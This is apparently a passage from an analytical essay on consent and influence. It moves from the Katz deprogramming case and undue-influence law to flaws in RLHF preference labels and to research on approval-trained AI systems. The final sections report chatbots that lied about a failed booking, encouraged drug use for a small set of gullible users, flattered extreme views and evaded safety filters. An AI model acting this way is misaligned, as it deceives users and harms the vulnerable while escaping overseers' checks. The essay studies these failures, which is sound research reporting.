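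The hearing had lasted more than two weeks. The parents' lawyers said the Church had used hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, fear and guilt, as the captors of American prisoners had done in the Korean War. The father of Barbara Underwood, who was 25 and had been a member for four years, said she had lost her wide interests and become childlike, but agreed on cross-examination that she looked healthy. A psychiatrist interviewed each member for about an hour and a quarter and reported short attention spans, poor memories and fixed smiles. He diagnosed "coercive persuasion", but said that Underwood had no standard mental illness. A psychologist found that the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war, but acknowledged that her findings fitted no category in the standard diagnostic manual.

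All five members testified that they had chosen their way of life. Nobody had locked them in, and one, Leslie Brown, had left for four days to think and then gone back. But their testimony showed that recruiters worked under another organisation's name and did not mention the Church or Moon until a newcomer had been with them for some time. A psychiatrist on the members' side said that coercive persuasion without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear was a speculative theory, and that the experiences the parents complained of usually accompany religious devotion. A psychologist who gave the members three tests found nothing wrong with them.

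The trial judge explained his decision partly by saying, "I could see the love here of a parent for his child", and added that he did not even have to go beyond that. But a parent's love, however real, is not evidence that an adult child has lost her judgement, and by this standard a loving atheist could have taken custody of a daughter who became a Methodist.

The Court of Appeal set the orders aside for two of the five, Jan Kaplan and John Hovard. It thought the phrase about artful and designing persons might have some meaning when applied to a measurable loss of property, but was "too vague to be applied in the world of ideas". The judges wrote that subliminal advertising, television and salesmanship expose everyone to artful people, and that nobody can measure how likely a person is to succumb. They also found that the law did not allow such control over an adult who was not gravely disabled,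 meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. If brainwashing had made the members ill, the parents should have used the mental health laws, which protected patients' rights. The court said that allowing anything less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

The court's remaining ground was religious freedom. The parents argued that religion was not at issue, only whether the members could still reason. As Robbins describes this argument in *Constructing cultist mind control*, if a cult coerces its members, their religion is not really free, so their claim to religious freedom loses its force. The judges saw that to decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed a member, a court would have to question the faith itself.

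They said reasonable minds could differ about whether brainwashing was a myth, and conceded that the parents' evidence, if believed, supported the claim that coercive persuasion had made the members easy to deceive. So even a judge who doubted that Kaplan's devotion was her own would have had to release her.

The decision carried a risk, because the parents' psychiatrist had been most worried about Hovard, one of the two whose orders the court set aside. A court could still have ordered treatment if he had become gravely disabled, but otherwise his parents could only try to persuade him.

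By then, the other three members had given up their appeals. While under their parents' control, they had dismissed their lawyers and consented to the conservatorships. Underwood's lawyers could not find out whether she had done so freely, and there were allegations that deprogrammers had worked in defiance of a court order. The three may have come to their senses, but if isolation and constant pressure discredit a conversion, the same is true of a recantation.

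Eleven years later, California's highest court approved a less intrusive response. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, it ruled 6 to 1 that two former members could sue the Church for fraud because recruiters had denied belonging to it. Such a suit penalises the recruiters' deception. The people who bring it say themselves that the Church wronged them, so nobody has to override their wishes.

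### How many people resisted the Church

The case for custody is strongest if the Church's methods were irresistible. Barker tested this claim by following more than a thousand people who attended the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's 1984 book on the study, Sexton (1984) reports that 10% of attendees joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Some accounts of the book put the share who joined at 8%, which does not affect the argument.

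Marc Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), an American study, found much the same. It followed people through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and in the end 9% joined. The joiners accepted the Church's beliefs no more fully than those who left late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This suggests that friends outside the Church influenced who joined, and that a worried parent might do more good by keeping in touch than by going to court.

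These figures refute the claim that hardly anyone could resist, but they don't show that the 10% joined freely, since a method can work on some people and not on others. Converting one visitor in ten over a weekend is a high rate by the standards of most churches, though the visitors had agreed to come and so were probably more receptive than the public at large. Still, nine in ten faced similar pressure and refused, so the fact that someone joined isn't enough to show that he could not have refused. To show that, a parent would need evidence about the particular son or daughter. Barker concluded, as quoted by Sexton, that the truth lay "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than the brainwashing one.

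The evidence of deception is better. Sexton reports that recruiters smothered guests with false affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the Church. Of the American members, 18% said they had not realised whose church it was until after they joined. Their original consent was worth little, but they stayed after learning the truth, which makes their later consent harder to discount.

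Barker's work also casts doubt on some of the testimony in *Katz*. Barker's 1986 review reports that former members whom deprogrammers had "treated" condemned the movements considerably more than those who had left on their own. Two former members testified for the parents. One had left after counselling under a temporary conservatorship. The other directed the Freedom Ranch centre in Arizona, and the parents' psychologist told the court that only the kind of therapy its staff provided would be appropriate. Both men may have told the truth, but the court could hardly treat them as neutral witnesses.

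Since most converts soon left anyway, waiting usually achieved what the parents wanted. Barker says that members whose parents had them kidnapped often went back more fanatical than before and stopped trusting their families. But waiting could also mean two years of eighteen-hour days for a young person, and in some groups the harm could be much worse. In November 1978, a year after *Katz*, more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, many by drinking poison on his orders. Barker points out that Jones's group differed markedly from other new religions, and most of them posed no such danger. But if there is good evidence that a group is preparing for mass suicide, Feinberg's rule that irreversible harm calls for a higher standard of voluntariness would justify stepping in much sooner.

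### Wills and undue influence

Courts set aside people's stated wishes when someone has improperly influenced their will. If Martin dies and leaves everything to the retreat, Ruth can claim undue influence, meaning roughly that the will expresses the organisers' wishes rather than his.

She generally has to prove it. According to *Proving Undue Influence* (2025), a paper by the trust company Greenleaf Trust, she needs evidence that the organisers exercised control over him, not just that they had a motive, an opportunity or even the power to do so. The evidence can be circumstantial, but it must amount to more than suspicion.

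In many American states, a presumption of undue influence helps Ruth. Mondaq's *Issues in trust estate litigation undue influence claims on the rise* quotes a standard legal summary, the Restatement of Property, under which the presumption arises if the accused had a confidential relationship with the giver and the circumstances around the gift were suspicious. The organisers must then produce evidence on their side, though Ruth still has to persuade the court. California goes further and shifts the burden of proof itself to the accused if he had a confidential relationship with the dead person, took an active part in getting the will made, and would benefit unduly, according to a 2019 appeal opinion reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. English courts make no such presumption about wills. According to vLex's *Undue Influence*, the accuser has to prove the charge and often fails.

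Judges can investigate such a charge because it concerns one document drawn up on a particular day. They can find out who phoned the solicitor, who was in the room when Martin gave his instructions, and how much the retreat stands to receive. They can also read his earlier wills, which show what he wanted before the calls began. In *Katz*, by contrast, the parents asked a court to explain years of a young woman's life from an interview, some drawings and the memories of people who disagreed about her religion.

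Judges can disagree about whether the evidence proves undue influence over a will. In a New Mexico case, a trial court voided a woman's will for undue influence, the Court of Appeals found the evidence insufficient, and the New Mexico Supreme Court then found it sufficient.

If Ruth wins, Martin's last valid will, made when he was free of the influence, normally takes effect. If he never made another, the general rules of inheritance apply, as they would for anybody. Either way, the judge does not have to work out what a wiser Martin would have wanted. A court could not do the same for Kaplan, who was alive and could change her mind about God. It would have been absurd to hold her to whatever she believed before she met the Church. Setting aside Martin's will also does not confine him, and since he is dead, nobody can inform him or ask him again.

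The law of wills is still open to the symmetry objection. Justia's *Undue Influence Legally Invalidating a Will* notes that a challenger may have to show that the will favours the person accused of undue influence in a way one would not otherwise expect. Suppose a widow leaves her house to the cleaner who ate lunch with her every day, and nothing to the son who never called. A judge who believes that property belongs in families may find this suspicious, even though it shows only that she liked the cleaner better. He should ask whether he would be as suspicious of a son who had helped his mother write a will in his own favour.

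California's legislature had already drawn a similar line between property and persons when the Court of Appeal decided *Katz*. Under an amendment that took effect in July 1977, a court could appoint a conservator for an adult's property if he was substantially unable to resist fraud or undue influence, but it could appoint one for the adult himself only if he could not provide for his own health, food, clothing or shelter. Parents whose son was signing away his house to a church could still ask a court to protect the house, but could no longer use the same argument to gain custody of him.

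## What human feedback reveals about people's values

A judge who suspects undue influence over a will can find out who was present when the dying man gave his instructions. An AI developer usually knows much less about the comparisons she trains a model on. HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, contains about 169,000 pairs of answers, each with little more than a label showing which answer an annotator chose. The developer needs to know whether the annotator had a preference at all before she can ask whether something distorted it.

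### Annotators who missed a swapped choice

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly switched the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether it also occurs when people rate AI outputs.

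Wu, the paper's author, recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find and pay study participants. Each participant compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and picked the better one in each. After half of these choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only the chosen answer. On four of these pages, the rejected answer appeared instead, labeled as the one the participant had selected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

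One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The participants made their original choices with both answers in view, and an ordinary training pipeline would have recorded those choices correctly. They could have preferred the answers they chose even if they didn't notice a later swap, so the finding doesn't show that 91% of ratings are worthless.

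The justifications suggest that many of the original choices had some basis. In 69 of the 200 cases, people who had not objected still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In 42 cases the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of this sorting, and 50 people is a small sample. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both on screen, so the rate could be quite different in ordinary annotation work.

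More important for training, Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People could disagree this often because they have no preference or because they have firm but different ones.

Choice blindness can also change what people want. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a switched face favoured it in later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Telling someone what she prefers and asking her to explain why may therefore make her prefer it.

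Developers increasingly ask AI models to compare outputs in place of people, so Wu put fifteen models through a similar test. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. But unlike the human participants, the models still had their earlier explanations in front of them. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without explaining it, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six others still almost never accepted it. Most models also gave up a choice they had correctly remembered when Wu urged them to reconsider, which is a form of sycophancy. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

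### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the HH-RLHF pairs, from 10% to 50%, and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

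The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 annotators prefer A and the fitted gap is about 2.2. If a random 20% of the labels are swapped, 72 of the 90 votes for A remain and 2 of the 10 votes for B become votes for A, for a total of 74. The gap falls to about 1.05, less than half its original size. But A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

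This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, because random errors weaken a signal long before they reverse it. Errors that all favour the same kind of answer are more dangerous. If 60 of 100 annotators would prefer A on its merits, but flattery in B leads 15 of them to choose B instead, those 15 wrong labels are enough for B to win 55 to 45.

A reward model's rankings can also change with little change in its accuracy. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model had almost the same accuracy as a model trained on the original labels, but it ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently. Wu also had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let the reward models pick the best. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped picked no better than chance, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as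 it got more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest winner left it largely intact. Flattery or a slanted question would probably also have the most effect on close calls, since an undecided annotator is easier to sway.

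Developers do miss errors on this scale. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that they had no opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

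Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in annotation. In their view, researchers have put great effort into combining ratings and very little into finding out whether the ratings express preferences. They illustrate the problem with PRISM, in which some people happened to rate exactly the same exchange more than once:

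- One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives nobody much to have a preference about.
- Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the annotator probably constructed a preference each time from whichever impression came first.
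- A third gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question. The 47 looks like a failure to read it, which the researchers call a measurement artefact.

The researchers found 44 exact repeats with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts do not measure how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers started from repeats that disagreed. Of all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

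Some of the 20% may be more sensible than they look, because PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same message together. An annotator might rate the same plain greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 10 beside three charming ones. The annotator would then have had a stable preference but used the scale differently each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: developers can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about the same value through several different items. Without overriding anyone, developers would then exclude or down-weight answers that show no sign of a preference, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and repair the question if it is at fault.

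The researchers acknowledge that an annotator would pass all the checks if she always took "helpful" to mean "comforting" while her colleagues took it to mean "informative". So would many of the people whose preferences critics have wanted to discount. Marcuse's factory worker would say he wanted a better car however often and however he was asked, and Beth, the philosopher whom brainwashers had taught to love hard work, would just as consistently say that she loved it. Consistency is evidence that a person has a preference, but it does not show how she came to have it.

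Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also introduce a bias. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for a way to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant much the same. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more lenient. But an annotator who gives almost every request 100 can hardly be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who think everything is dangerous. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

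Ratings contain some information about what people value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they cared about with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality such as factuality did not favour answers that scored higher on an automated, text-based measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants had found strong on that quality. This mismatch between stated priorities and ratings may therefore be partly due to the researchers' measure rather than to people misunderstanding themselves. People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers also rewarded length less than others did.

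On the other hand, features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the text-based measures. Most participants held about six conversations, and using what the researchers knew about a particular person improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. A developer can learn something from ratings about what people tend to like, but much less about what any one of them values.

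### Different questions, different answers

Developers can influence annotators' answers through the instructions they write, the training they give and the question they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People then watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred.

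People can reasonably judge a clip in at least two ways, by the points scored in it or by the quality of the decisions it shows. Suppose each move loses one point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Two clips start four moves from the goal and last three moves. In the first, the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −3 + 2 = −1. In the second, it heads straight for the goal and scores −3. The first clip scores more points, but it leaves the vehicle seven moves from the goal, so the final total can reach only −1 − 7 + 50 = 42. The second leaves it one move away, so the total can reach −3 − 1 + 50 = 46, which means the second clip shows better decisions. If people prefer the second clip for that reason, an algorithm that assumes they judge by points will misinterpret their choice.

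The researchers tried to make people's answers fit one assumption or the other. They succeeded with both assumptions when they displayed the relevant numbers beside each clip, in groups of about 40 people, and when they taught people to calculate the numbers themselves, in groups of ten. When the trained people moved to a new game, only those who had learned to count points still judged significantly more by the rule they had learned.

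Changing the question had small effects. Three groups of nine people each saw a different wording: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording shifted answers significantly towards counting points, while the third made no significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers reused the third wording and tried a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but neither produced a significant shift in the intended direction. Experiments with groups this small can show that wording sometimes matters, but not how much it would matter to professional annotators who compare pieces of text.

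Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their method as an improvement, with good reason. If people answer in the way the algorithm assumes they will, it will usually learn more accurately what they want, although in one condition people followed the rule they had learned and the algorithm still did worse. The researchers also say that they did not try to change what people valued, only how they expressed it. They could be fairly confident of this because they had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. Outside a game, annotators have no such point values. If a day of training makes them prefer cautious medical answers, their choices do not show whether they have learned to express a concern they already had or have acquired a new one.

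### Why choices alone cannot reveal values

This is a case of a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state precisely. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R says how much the person values each outcome, and the planner p turns those values into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair that fits:

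p(R) = π

Suppose a man plays a slot machine every Friday until his wages are gone. He may love gambling and be good at doing what he loves, or he may value his savings but be unable to resist the machine. He may also value nothing and act from habit, or hate gambling and always do what he hates. All four explanations predict the same behavior.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the man's actual behaviour whatever he values. Every such pair fits what he does, so his behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and somebody has to decide how far to trust it.

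When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the man's values and planner together. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, because one can build them from the man's behaviour with very little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible explanation would be longer because it would have to specify his complicated biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to say why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the man's values and his planner gives an explanation about as simple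 as the original.

A practical developer may reply that nobody would believe that a man always does what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. They point out that people judge what others want all the time and often agree, and they infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that building a few simple ones into an AI system would let it learn the rest from data. One might be that an act a person regrets every Saturday morning was probably a mistake. The gambler's wife would readily accept that, but the gambler might say that his regret is only a hangover and that Friday night shows what he really loves.

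### Seventy people who choose A

The problem is more serious when both explanations are sensible. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about back pain, and 70 choose answer A, which recommends gentle exercise, over answer B, which recommends a week in bed. The data would be the same whether 70 annotators value what A offers and 30 prefer B, or only 40 favour A and some influence led 30 of the other 60 to choose it.

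A developer can measure how much an influence changed people's choices by comparing them with a second, randomly chosen group that was not exposed to it. Suppose 70% of the first group chose A. If 70% of the second group also choose A, the influence made no difference to the total, and if 40% do, it added 30 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, though with ten in each it fairly easily could. The experiment does not identify which people changed their answers, so the developer can correct the total but cannot pick out individual ratings to discount.

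Even with proof that the influence caused the change, the developer still has to decide whether to trust the 70 measured with it or the 40 measured without it. If the influence was a half-hour lesson on how people recover from back pain, most of us would trust the annotators who took it and treat the 40 as the result of knowing too little. But most of us would trust the annotators who weren't influenced if the influence was a line in answer A praising the reader's intelligence. The numbers and the proof are the same in both cases, but only the lesson gave people a reason to prefer A. To recognize that difference, the developer has to know something about back pain, and about what counts as a reason, that isn't in the ratings.

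Sometimes no group can be kept from the influence. If the influence is an upbringing, or a chatbot that nearly everyone already uses, a developer can at best find people who have been exposed to it to different degrees, and they will probably differ in other ways too.

### Asking people which influences were fair

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that a developer who does not want to impose her own view cannot start by letting people decide which influences count as manipulation. He discusses proposals to give AI systems the combined values of a whole society, few of which anyone has yet put into practice. Whoever builds such a system must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The combined values cannot settle these questions, because they do not exist until someone has answered them.

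A designer can get the result he wants by including only people who agree with him, asking them loaded questions, or grouping their answers the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders can change the values themselves, through propaganda or forced assimilation. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with him. An AI system that follows the values of all living people would then follow the killer's values, because everyone left alive shares them, and the killings might not be wrong by those values.

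Baum uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that shifts a society's combined values in the direction the person acting wants. Even teaching ethics can be manipulation in this sense, and he thinks such teaching is good. He therefore needs a standard to separate good manipulations from bad ones. Any standard will affect the combined values, so he concludes that nobody can derive the standard from them.

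The back-pain annotators show how the circle works. Suppose the developer asks them whether the influence was fair, and everyone who favours A says yes while everyone who favours B says no. The exposed group then calls the influence fair by 70 to 30, and the unexposed group calls it unfair by 60 to 40. To get a verdict, she has to choose which group to ask, which is the question she hoped they would settle. Always asking the people whom the influence has not reached would not be safe either, since a class that has never studied ethics may see no point in studying it.

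People's opinions still have some use under Baum's argument. If both groups say that a developer must not forge ratings, their verdict does not depend on the influence that separates them, though it may depend on other influences that reached them both. Baum lists three possible sources for a standard: laws that a society has already adopted by a fair procedure, principles about who should have a say and how to measure their views, and moral theories that do not rest on a count of opinions. He also suggests hybrid systems, which would follow people's combined values except where the result is ruled out by an independent standard, such as people's total well-being, which somebody would still have to choose and defend.

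### What a developer can measure and what she has to judge

| What the developer does | What she can find out | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shows annotators some of the same pairs again later | How often their answers change | Whether a changed answer is a mistake or a second thought |
| Rewords the question or reverses the order of the answers | How far the answers depend on presentation | Which wording asks what she ought to be asking |
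| Spares a random group some influence | How far the influence moves the total | Which group's answers deserve more weight |

The measurements can be inexpensive. A developer with 10,000 comparisons could repeat 500 of them. Suppose 100 of the repeated answers change. If the changes come from random slips, and every answer has the same probability e of being a slip, two answers to the same pair will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 100/500, or 0.2, gives an e of about 11%. Slips at that rate would shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, so the true rate could be higher.

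It is hardest to judge whether an influence is manipulative when it is the developer's own. Suppose her written guidelines raise the share of annotators who prefer cautious answers from 40% to 70%. She will naturally think of this as training, and she may be right. But a competitor whose guidelines taught annotators to prefer bold answers would say the same about his. To object to his guidelines, she needs a complaint that does not apply equally to hers, such as that his misstate how often bold answers are wrong.

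## How AI systems trained on approval come to change their users

A developer can reread her own guidelines if she suspects they have pushed annotators too far. But the system she trains may also influence the people who judge it, in ways she did not choose. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It could find healthy meals that she enjoys, or it could soothe her worries about her health until she eats burgers without guilt, which may be easier. Either way, she would be satisfied and give the assistant a good rating.

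The incentive arises in four steps:

1. Developers reward a system for the approval it receives.
2. A person's approval depends on what the system does and also on the person's own beliefs, tastes and mood.
3. Some of the system's actions change those beliefs, tastes and moods.
4. Training strengthens whatever actions tend to precede approval, whether they improved Alice's diet or changed what she thinks of burgers.

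An AI system trained on approval can come to change its users without anyone intending it, just as a feed can learn what keeps people scrolling. Training rewards changes that make users more likely to approve, but this does not show how often such changes occur. That depends on how easily people change, whether the system finds a way to change them during training, and whether its reward includes the approval they give afterwards.

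### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers usually describe a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function, R, that scores each step. The engineers then look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total score. R stays the same throughout.

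Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each state of mind, θ, that the person might be in. An action can now change the person as well as the world. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state of mind θ, leads to a new state s′ and a new state of mind θ′. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

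Since the same action can now receive different scores from the same person at different times, somebody has to decide which scores count. One natural answer is to score each step by what the person thinks of it at that moment and add up the results:

Total = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + R_θ2(step 2) + …

Carroll and colleagues think that a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the rule of judging each outcome by the user's preferences at that moment, because a click reflects what the user wants when he clicks. They compare this rule with seven others, such as judging every outcome by the user's original preferences.

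Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants more of them. The full set of scores appears in an appendix, for a second example that the researchers describe as mathematically identical:

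| | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10 + 10 = 20, and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, so the best policy is to leave him alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over H steps the totals are 10H and 100H − 200, so showing him conspiracy theories earns more whenever there are three or more steps. Over thirty steps, it earns 2,800, compared with 300 for leaving him alone. Once Bob has changed, stopping also lowers the system's total, because he would score the first step of being left alone at −100.

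Even if the man scored the first step towards becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000, the system would still change him whenever it planned at least thirteen steps ahead. The problem therefore remains if, as a sceptic may object, the original numbers are rigged and a man who really dreaded that outcome would score the first step much lower. He could keep lowering the score to protect himself from longer plans, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist he might become could raise his own scores in response, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

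A more general proof covers cases where a person can change in only one way and cannot change back. If the changed person would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them, because any loss from changing them occurs only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

In the second example with these numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired but wants more nudges once she has some energy. By the same calculation, the trainer does best by nudging her, and many people in her position would be grateful. So we can calculate when a system gains by changing someone, but we have to judge from other facts whether the change is bad for them.

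### Why planning less far ahead is only a partial cure

A system that looked only one or two steps ahead would not influence Bob. Developers could therefore try to prevent unwanted influence by making their systems short-sighted, like the feed that maximises only the next click.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less next month, and a system optimized only for short-term results has no incentive to avoid such headlines. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to reduce clickbait. A developer who shortens the horizon to protect Bob may therefore get more clickbait.

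Developers have mostly rewarded chatbots for single answers or short conversations, so a chatbot gains little reward from slowly converting a user like Bob, but it can gain a good deal from flattering him while he decides how to rate an answer. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect sycophancy from chatbots than long campaigns to change people's tastes, at least until developers reward them for approval over months.

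### Models trained on simulated users

Companies have reason to train chatbots on their users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which are free, instead of paying annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a chatbot is trained this way. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

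The experiments used four kinds of conversation. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they longed to take drugs or steal. A booking chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when its booking tool had failed, since the user could not see the error. A chatbot that was asked about politics learned to agree with users however extreme their views were. A chatbot advising users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share who went ahead.

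Only the conversations about trying something harmful resemble Bob's case. There the chatbot's answer changed what the user did, which affected how he rated the rest of the conversation. But the researchers programmed the users to enjoy the harmful act and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, a setup the researchers call unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the user already wanted the drugs. The chatbot learned to please him, which is still bad, but it did not have to make him want something new.

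Most people would presumably not thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot's instructions described these users as gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the researchers no longer told it that the users were gullible.

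A chatbot can gain approval by treating even a small group of users differently. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are gullible and approve only of encouragement, and the other 980 only of sensible advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 20 thumbs up, and one that gives everyone sensible advice gets 980. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give each what it approves of and get all 1,000. An inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gullible user, and would then find nothing wrong.

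The usual safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but even when these made up three quarters of it, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, although it scored better on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model often missed this.

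The researchers also let some models write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who read it would see stated concern for the user's interests, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. It also does not support the prediction that planning further ahead makes things worse. When the researchers rewarded the chatbot over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, and they may be right. They found the same pattern of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but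 all of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

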